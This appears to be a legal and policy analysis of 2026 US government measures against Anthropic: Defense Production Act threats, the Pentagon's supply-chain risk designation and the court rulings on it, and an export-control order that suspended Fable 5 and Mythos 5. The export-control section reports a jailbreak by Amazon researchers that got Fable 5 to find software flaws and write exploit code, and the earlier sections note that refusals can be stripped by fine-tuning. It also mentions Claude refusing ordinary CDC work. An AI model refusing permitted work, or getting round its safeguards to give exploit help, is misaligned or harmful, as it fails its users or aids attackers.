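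Since Commerce could override that objection, Anthropic might have done better to focus on the word "allocate". Officials in the Korean War allocated aluminum and copper because there was not enough for both military and civilian buyers. Deleting a clause from a contract does not ration a scarce supply. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that the government had never used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. The government probably had the slightly better reading of the words, but a judge would have had almost no precedent for applying them this way.

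### A retrained model

An order to retrain Claude without its safety training would have been much harder to defend. Developers shape a model's behavior during training, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and Anthropic also trains Claude against a written set of principles. Lee and colleagues argue that removing this training produces a fundamentally different system whose behavior is unpredictable. They probably overstate the technical obstacle, because researchers have often removed refusals from openly released models with a little extra training and kept most of the models' abilities. But Anthropic's legal argument does not depend on how difficult the work is, because the order would still require someone to make a model that the company does not sell.

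Baker reports that agencies including the Department of Homeland Security read Title I broadly, as allowing the government to force companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily make. He objects that if Congress had intended this, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The major questions doctrine supports his objection. Commerce's regulation also lets a company refuse an order for an item it does not supply.

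The government's best reply is that the act's definition of services covers the development of critical technology, which could include retraining Claude. The government could add that Anthropic had already tuned a version of Claude for national security customers, so tuning another would be a service it performed. There is a partial precedent from March 2020, when Trump directed his health secretary to use Title I to make General Motors accept contracts for ventilators, which the company did not normally produce. But General Motors was already preparing to build them with a specialist manufacturer and did not fight the order, so the case never tested whether the government could force an unwilling company to make something new.

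The dispute resembles Apple's refusal to write software for the FBI, but Rozenshtein thinks the government would have had a stronger legal position against Anthropic than it had against Apple. The FBI could rely only on the general language of the All Writs Act, whereas the DPA expressly authorizes the government to compel production. He still doubts that courts would readily make a company build something at odds with its own product.

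Forced retraining would also have raised a free speech question. If a developer's choices about what a model will and won't do are editorial choices, an order to reverse them might compel the company to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some algorithmic selection of content is protected expression, but several justices doubted how far that protection extends. It is unclear how the Court would treat the training of a language model.

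Title I excludes employment contracts, so the government could order Anthropic to retrain Claude but could not use the same power to stop its researchers from quitting. If enough of them resigned, Anthropic might truthfully say it could no longer perform the contract.

### The same order to several developers

The government can apply Title I to a whole industry when it wants something supplied. AP reports that Presidents Clinton and George W. Bush used the act to keep electricity and natural gas flowing to California's utilities during the state's energy crisis. In March 2020 Trump found that health and medical resources in general, whoever made them, were scarce and essential, and he authorized his health secretary to control their distribution throughout the civilian market.

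The government could use the same approach with frontier developers by placing a rated order with each of them for access to its newest model, so that officials could test the model for dangerous cyber capabilities. These companies already sell access to their models, and the order would interfere little with their products. They would have a better objection if the government demanded a model before its release, because they could say that they do not supply unfinished models to anyone. That objection would be weaker for companies that already let the Commerce Department's testing center examine their models.

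Such orders would only give each company similar duties to carry out on its own. To compare test results or agree on a release schedule, the companies would need separate protection from antitrust law, which the act offers only through voluntary agreements under Section 708.

Hegseth's January memorandum came closer to a uniform rule than his DPA threat did, because it set the same term for every AI supplier that wanted Pentagon business, while the threat targeted only Anthropic. But the memorandum did not produce uniform contracts. Hours after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI announced an agreement that it said upheld the same two principles, on surveillance and on human responsibility for the use of force. According to Lee and colleagues, OpenAI relied on technical safeguards and its own staff working alongside government personnel, whereas Anthropic had wanted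 contractual prohibitions.

### An order not to train

A pause is harder to fit into the act, which Congress wrote to get things made. Its opening findings state that national security depends on American industry's ability to supply materials and services. The presidents in the cases above wanted more gas, more ventilators or faster delivery, whereas a government that ordered developers to stop training would be trying to prevent production.

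The argument for such an order is still stronger than it first appears, because rationing always stops somebody from making something. When officials moved aluminum to aircraft factories in the Korean War, manufacturers of civilian goods had less to work with. Under the act's findings, defense may require diverting "certain materials and facilities from ordinary use". Commerce's regulations go further and allow it to issue allocation orders to stop or reduce production of an item or to stop using particular facilities. A data center is a facility in the ordinary sense of the word. The act also has a policy of reducing the country's vulnerability to terrorist attacks, and the government could argue that a model able to break into power grids or hospitals would increase that vulnerability.

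However, an allocation normally moves a resource to somebody who needs it for defense. A pause alone would leave thousands of chips idle without supplying anyone. Commerce's regulations reserve allocation mainly for shortages that priority orders cannot solve, and a fear that models are becoming too capable is not a shortage. A judge would probably see an order to pause as an attempt to turn a supply statute into an AI licensing system, and would want much clearer language from Congress.

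Title I also bars the president from controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without serious disruption and hardship. The U.S. Code notes that Congress rewrote this provision in 1953 to end most controls on the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes the required findings as a condition for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for control of the civilian market. The provision also mentions only materials, so a government lawyer could argue that computing time is a service and falls outside the limit, though that argument would be a weak basis for halting an industry.

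Diverting computing power would be easier to defend than prohibiting training. If the military or the operators of critical infrastructure urgently needed capacity to find and repair software flaws, the government could require each developer to reserve part of its data centers for that work. Training would then slow at every company that received the order. The need would have to be real, because internal documents showing that officials mainly wanted a slowdown would badly damage the government's case in court. The slowdown might be modest, because a developer could keep training on its remaining chips or rent more.

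Recent practice gives some encouragement to a president who wants to stretch the act. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) criticizes administrations of both parties for turning a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. But his criticism is about subsidies for favored industries, and companies seldom sue to refuse a subsidy. Decades of financing under the act are therefore weak evidence of whether judges would let a president use Title I to stop a business from operating.

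### The act's expiry date

A clause in a funding bill, H.R. 6500, printed in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, moved the DPA's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed the bill on 2 September, according to the National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA’s TSCA Fee Authority* (2026). Title I and the information powers in Title VII were therefore still available in October, when the administration turned to the act to increase refining output, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

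Congress could let the act lapse in December, as it did from October into November 2025. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expects lawmakers to return from the November elections to several deadlines that fall on the same day. The likely outcomes are full-year funding, another short extension or a mixture of the two. If the act lapsed, a president could no longer issue new Title I orders to developers, though the provision for voluntary agreements would survive.

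The House bill that would confine Title I to declared emergencies would also extend the act until 30 September 2031. By mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. Representative Warren Davidson proposed attaching a rewrite of the same name to the annual defense bill, but by late October the Senate had not brought its own version of that bill to the floor. Until Congress passes a longer extension, any reporting duty or order that a president imposes on AI developers under the DPA will depend on powers that are due to expire on 11 December.

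## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from military procurement

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February 2026, before the Pentagon's deadline that day, President Trump told every federal agency in a social media post to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced in a second post that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, reprints both posts.

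The ban on commercial activity was potentially the most damaging part of the announcement. Amazon and Google supply much of Anthropic's computing power and also sell cloud services to the military. If Hegseth had enforced the ban literally, they would have had to choose between Anthropic and the military. The government later conceded in court that no statute supported the ban, but Hegseth never withdrew it.

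Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. Hegseth formalized the exclusion on 3 March by signing determinations against Anthropic under two statutes, and the company received his letters the next day. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all parts of the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Defense Department work.

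Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, wrote the supporting analysis, a four-page memo dated three days after the announcements. He was still negotiating with Anthropic at the time. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying, "I think we are very close here."

### Two definitions of a supply-chain risk

Both statutes let the government exclude a supplier without the usual procedures for barring a contractor. Congress enacted the first, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign-made components would expose military systems to attack. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which contains the provision Hegseth used, 41 U.S.C. 4713. Lawfare, a national security law site, found only one earlier publicly reported use of either power.

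| | Section 3252 | FASCSA, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Contracts within reach | Defense Department | Potentially all federal contracts |
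| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful, by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force |

Anthropic had to sue twice because FASCSA sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit. It filed both cases on 9 March.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

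Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim in August. She held that Congress had aimed section 3252 at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a product. Anthropic had stated its two restrictions openly and defended them in months of polite emails. She wrote that a supplier does not become a potential adversary whenever it "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

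By then the government had largely given up its technical argument. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic's executives testified that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it or see the military's prompts, and that the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this. It argued instead that any developer could hide a flaw in a future model, and that it no longer trusted Anthropic.

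Hegseth had also failed to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work, as the secretary must do before using section 3252. He sent six identical notices that discussed no alternatives. One obvious alternative was to stop buying Claude, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the transition. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

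Lin also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. To prove this, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial motive for the measures. The government could still have won by showing that it would have acted the same way without those statements. Lin relied heavily on the officials' words. Michael had written that the risk grew when Anthropic began acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling".

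The government replied that it had tolerated Anthropic's safety advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused its terms. But Lin observed that the same restrictions had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon had cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work and praised Claude. She also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services days before calling the company a risk, and the White House was soon discussing how to work with it on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

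The timing is weaker evidence than Lin suggests. Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms and criticized them in the same public statement on 26 February, so a punishment the next day could have been a response to either. Michael's memo is much stronger evidence that the criticism was a motive, because he listed Anthropic's conduct in the press among his reasons for treating the company as a threat.

Anthropic also won on due process, because officials had excluded it from government work without first giving it a chance to respond. It lost mainly on its claim that Trump's instruction had exceeded his constitutional powers.

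### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was skeptical of Anthropic's case from the start. In April it refused to suspend the FASCSA designation before ruling. The court described the harm as "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site. It weighed this against the danger of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war.

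In September, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. The National Law Review explains that the decision turned on the word "manipulate", which Katsas thought did not always imply bad intent. He read FASCSA as covering what a supplier does to a product's function, whatever the supplier's reasons, so it was enough that Anthropic had trained Claude not to perform certain tasks. Katsas accepted that Lin had reasonably found no bad motive, but he held that such a motive mattered only under section 3252, which refers to an adversary and to subversion. The two courts could therefore both be right about the statutes.

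The two rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts. Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" (MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). Yet in the California case, neither side disputed that the military's usage policy was only a contractual limit, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. The government's main example of Claude refusing official work came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

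A narrower version of Katsas's worry is still reasonable. Anthropic trains every Claude model and could train the next one to refuse tasks its policy forbids. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch a consistent refusal, but no test can cover every situation a weapon might encounter. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, is more critical. It points out that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, and that the majority relied partly on a theoretical ability to push updates.

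The majority also accepted Hegseth's view that no less intrusive measure would work. It thought he could prefer a "clean break" to a slow review of every system that used Claude, and that ending the contract for the same stated reasons would have hurt Anthropic's reputation just as much. On retaliation, it found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term.

The court rejected the due process claim because the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let the company contest them afterwards. In its brief, however, Anthropic (2026) said it received the determination itself on 19 March, ten days after it sued.

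Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She applied the interpretive rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific items before it. Because "otherwise manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she read it as covering only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

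The majority's reading has some support, because the list also includes extracting data, which a company can do without malice. But Henderson's reading is probably better, because the majority's covers so much ordinary business. The National Law Review notes that the government could now designate a software supplier merely because it can send customers updates or cut off those who do not pay.

### The request for rehearing

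On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and others supported the request (Foretek (2026), *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

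Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thinks one is likely in this case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, he points to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed earlier rulings that had favored the executive. If the court refuses to rehear the case, Anthropic will have 90 days to petition the Supreme Court. The government's appeal against Lin's first injunction was on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered its case, and the National Law Review reports no further action in California since she made the injunction permanent.

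### How much the exclusion hurt Anthropic

Anthropic's Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company announced that its revenue was running at about $14 billion a year. Losing the contract would have cost it less than 1% of its revenue, so it could easily afford to refuse.

The greater danger was that other customers would leave. Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could cost it between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and related clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competing model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to weapons.

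Much of this alarm probably came from Hegseth's post, which went far beyond the formal designation. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Officially, Arbitrarily and Capriciously Designated a Supply Chain Risk*, Amodei tried to calm customers by explaining that the designation was narrow and need not affect the vast majority of them. This doesn't contradict the estimate Anthropic gave Lin, which assumed the government would be allowed to enforce everything it had announced.

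Lin's injunction in March removed the broadest threats within a month, so nobody knows how Anthropic would have coped with them for longer. The company has since prospered. The D.C. Circuit noted a reported valuation of more than $900 billion, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic still estimates that the exclusion cost it billions in lost business. Its rapid growth does not disprove this, because it might have grown even faster without the exclusion. Whatever the size of the loss, it was not enough to make Anthropic change its terms.

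Anthropic is still losing some business because of the FASCSA designation. Federal contracts can prohibit suppliers from using its products "as part of the performance of the contract", and it is unclear whether that covers, for example, an accounting tool built on Claude. The National Law Review expects some contractors to stop using Anthropic's products entirely to avoid the question.

The government's need for Anthropic's models weakened its position. The military used them in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC. In April, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment" from the contract dispute, but the government still had less power to punish a company whose best model it wanted.

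Almost nine months after the announcements, Anthropic had kept both restrictions and the Pentagon was still excluding it. On 20 November Michael said that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities" and claimed that Anthropic's terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. His claim about the terms goes beyond the record before Lin, which shows that Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

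### What the rivals accepted

Competition made the Pentagon's threat credible. Hegseth told Amodei at a meeting on 24 February that the department had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. By then Google, OpenAI and xAI had reportedly accepted the "any lawful use" wording for at least some work.

OpenAI's same-day agreement for classified systems kept Anthropic's two limitations. OpenAI had reportedly also accepted use for any lawful purpose, with the limitations set out separately. *Legal Analysis of the February 27, 2026 Supply Chain Risk Designation*, an anonymous critique, reports that Fortune found it unclear how both could be true.

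Whether OpenAI's limits were as firm as Anthropic's probably depends on who decides disputed cases. A developer whose contract bans mass surveillance outright can object to a program that government lawyers consider legal. The government has a stronger claim to the final word if the contract permits every lawful use and describes safeguards elsewhere. The Pentagon could hardly call Anthropic's limits a security risk if it had accepted equally firm ones from OpenAI. If OpenAI's limits were weaker, it won the business by making concessions that Anthropic refused to make.

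Amodei took the second view. In a memo to staff that soon leaked, he called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and said much of the messaging from OpenAI and the Pentagon was "just straight up lies". He later apologized for the memo. After signing OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, its chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly urged the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company, which would have ended Anthropic's disadvantage.

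The Pentagon's buying power brought the rivals closer to the government's terms, but only by making each fear losing business to the others. The companies did not have to deal with one another, and the term they had in common removed limits on how the military could use their models. A company that wanted stricter limits had good reason to keep quiet, since a rival could replace it within hours.

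Anthropic's competitors still sought the Pentagon's money, but parts of the industry defended Anthropic against exclusion because other suppliers could imagine being punished the same way. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief for Anthropic from employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity. Four technology trade associations also supported Anthropic. The podcaster Robert Wiblin reports that OpenAI and Microsoft themselves backed the effort to overturn the designation. Trade groups representing government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, without findings or a hearing.

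### Procurement and a common safety standard

The government already uses its purchasing power to set common standards. A cloud company that wants to sell to federal agencies generally needs authorization under FedRAMP, a program with shared security requirements. Claude obtained this authorization at the highest level in 2025. Agencies could require safety tests of frontier models in the same way. For example, they could require every developer to run the same test for dangerous cyber capabilities, show the results to government evaluators and report any escape from a test environment. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, which would be a modest step in this direction.

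Developers would probably accept such terms more readily than Anthropic accepted "any lawful use". The tests would cost little compared with the value of access to the federal market, and no company would have to abandon a principle it had publicly defended. If every contract included the same clause, a cautious developer would also lose less by complying, because its rivals would have to comply too.

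But a contract clause most naturally covers the product the government buys. Anthropic already makes a separate version of Claude for national security customers, and a developer could meet a strict standard for that version while releasing a less carefully tested model to everyone else. Many of the gravest risks arise during training or internal use, before there is a product to sell. The government could require a supplier to follow the standard throughout its business, but that would be legally riskier. In 2021, President Biden used procurement law to require federal contractors' workers to be vaccinated, and at least three appeals courts concluded that he had probably exceeded his authority.

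A developer that would lose less than 1% of its revenue by leaving the federal market might also prefer that loss to delaying an important model by several months. The government could put more revenue at risk by threatening to exclude the developer from other contractors' work as well, and the D.C. Circuit has made that threat easier to carry out. But its ruling also makes safety training a possible ground for exclusion. Models refuse to help design biological weapons because developers train them to, and under the majority's reading that training can count as manipulation. The Pentagon is unlikely to object to that refusal, but a developer can't know in advance which safeguards a future defense secretary will tolerate. If the government wanted developers to adopt a common standard, it would need to promise that following the standard could never be grounds for a designation.

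## The export-control order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The Pentagon spent months trying to change Anthropic's contract terms and failed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department sent the company a letter, and within hours Anthropic had withdrawn its two newest models from all customers worldwide. The letter relied on export-control law, which governs what American companies may send or disclose to foreigners.

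Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the same underlying model powers both. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defensive cybersecurity.

### From Amazon's warning to the shutdown

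Within two days of the release, Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 that got past some of its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so officials had reason to take its warning seriously. On Thursday, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly relayed the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Rasser, 2026, *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*). A person quoted by Politico said the administration had asked Amazon for feedback (as cited in Hindustan Times, *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*).

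Officials spent much of Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Amodei joined three calls with Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and argued that they had misunderstood the problem. A senior White House official later called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove the model and nobody had told it beforehand of a national security threat.

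Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. It required Anthropic to get a Commerce Department license before providing either model to any foreign person, anywhere. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening and left its other models running.

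The two sides still disagree about how serious the weakness was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic says Amazon's technique led Fable 5 to point out a number of software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. It also says that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws and that every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration.

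If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 took almost nothing away from attackers. But Anthropic ran those tests itself, and the government does not appear to have published its evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the question. Semafor reported that officials also suspected a China-linked group had already used the technique, according to Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic's AI model*. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

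### What Anthropic did to get the models back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials the following Monday, and talks continued daily. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) notes that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards than Fable 5. It went to a list of institutions that the government could check, whereas anybody could sign up for Fable 5.

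On 30 June Lutnick ended the license requirement for both models. Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on 1 July, though some accounts give the date as 30 June. After the requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to its other partners in the United States and abroad. The next day it announced that access to both models was back, but did not say whether every partner was included.

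The government's immediate demand was a fix. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests to the main model, and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often.

Officials wanted something about future models as well. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government "on protocols and standards and releases". Four days later, Anthropic published a fuller list of commitments:

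- Government testers will get expanded early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, before a broad release.
- Anthropic will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research on AI security.
- It will work with the government and other developers toward a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

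Neither side appears to have published a formal bargain, and Anthropic had already been letting officials test its models for nearly two years. But losing its best product for 18 days gave Anthropic a strong reason to offer whatever would prevent a repeat. Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* quotes a post in which Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic had to obtain something close to government approval for release, which Congress has never required of developers.

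The episode also led Anthropic to begin working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on a draft framework for scoring the severity of jailbreaks. The draft rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Agreement on these criteria would have been useful in June, when Anthropic and the White House disagreed about whether a jailbreak technique was dangerous. But the framework is voluntary, and Anthropic did not name OpenAI among the companies drafting it.

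### How one letter can impose a license requirement

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department authority over "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security exercises this authority through the Export Administration Regulations. It usually controls a product by adding it to a public list. It can also act much faster by sending a private "is informed" letter to one company, as it did with Nvidia in 2022.

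Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world and a product that had needed no license.

The regulation Lutnick cited was a poor match for such a broad order. It concerns military-intelligence uses by a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but his letter put a Canadian programmer under the same restriction as a Chinese intelligence officer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick did not say what military-intelligence use the models made possible. He also cited a provision that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which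 fits a frontier model better.

The order reached people inside the United States through the deemed-export rule, which treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, a manufacturer that shows controlled designs to a Brazilian engineer in Texas has, under the rule, exported them to Brazil. The rule does not apply to releases to US citizens or permanent residents.

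### How a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably verify its users' nationality in real time. It already blocked access from inside China, but blocking by location would not have been enough, because the order barred access for a French student in Boston but not for an American tourist in Paris. Payment details do not reveal citizenship either. Because mistakes could bring criminal penalties, Anthropic shut the models off for everyone.

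The letter also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Rozenshtein warned that a control on model weights could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Two weeks into the work on a fix, Lutnick's letter of 26 June lifted this restriction for Mythos 5, but it remained in place for Fable 5 until 30 June.

The shutdown was worldwide partly because the order came suddenly. With a few months' notice, a developer could check identity documents and keep serving Americans, although this would be expensive and many customers would resent it. The law firm Steptoe has suggested in *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* that global firms might have to decide by citizenship which staff may use which AI tools. If developers prepare to check citizenship, the next such order could affect far fewer people. The arrangement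 for Mythos 5 was simpler because the government approved whole institutions, so nobody had to check each employee's citizenship.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Fable 5 is a hosted model, meaning it runs on servers controlled by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Users send it prompts and receive answers over the internet. The legal dispute is about what, if anything, Anthropic exports when the user is foreign.

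The government's case is strongest for the model's weights, which Rozenshtein calls the cleanest fit for export control because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Biden administration had put some weights on the control list, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded that rule in May 2025. Customers never receive a hosted model's weights, so a control on the weights would mainly affect foreign employees.

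The model's answers might also count as exports. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some software for cyberattacks is controlled. If Fable 5 told a foreign user how to build such software, the answer might need a license. But Lutnick restricted the models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make. Very few of Fable 5's answers concern cyberattacks, so for this theory to justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

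The hardest claim to defend is that access alone is an export. The Harvard Law Review analysis relies on a 2016 rule in which Commerce explained that potential access to technology is not a release because it does not reveal the technology. Commerce has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. That suggests many members thought existing law did not cover such use, although legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

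Commerce never set out its legal answer in court. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, Loveless gives an export attorney's argument for the government. The attorney argues that these controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is exactly the kind of capability they exist to govern. Commerce could add that a foreign rival can train its own model on another model's answers, a process called distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese developers do this.

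In response, the Harvard analysis compares a hosted model with object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though an engineer can work backward from it to something like the original source code. This comparison is a good answer for foreign users in the United States, but it is less convincing for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is still an export. Even so, users abroad receive only text from Fable 5, not any part of the program.

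The Commerce Department probably had the power to keep foreigners from getting the weights, but probably not to require a license for every foreign prompt. A judge might still have hesitated to rule that it lacked that second power in the first days, when officials were claiming that the model could help attackers.

### The questions from Congress and the Legion lawsuit

On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House, led by Representative Sam Liccardo, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the statute requires before the government identifies an emerging technology. They also asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Commerce had tested them all against the same standard, and whether it would send equivalent letters to other developers. The letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent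 Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), requested a reply by 26 June. Commerce does not appear to have answered publicly.

The only reported lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers. It employs programmers in Canada who lost access to Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that Commerce had gone beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows. Legion also argued that the model was informational material, which Congress has exempted from the president's emergency economic powers.

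Legion called its harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", saying it could not regain ground lost to competitors during the suspension (CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*). Its chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, told Bloomberg he was worried about the precedent and asked what would stop the government from doing the same to OpenAI.

Legion dropped the case within days of the order's withdrawal (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 2026). No judge ruled on any of its arguments. Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said afterwards that every company building on American AI still faced "the same threat of arbitrary disruption" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026).

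The Export Control Reform Act would also make a future order harder to challenge, because it exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute people ordinarily use to challenge federal agencies. A developer would therefore have to argue that Commerce had acted entirely outside its powers or had violated the Constitution, and both are harder to prove than a poorly reasoned decision.

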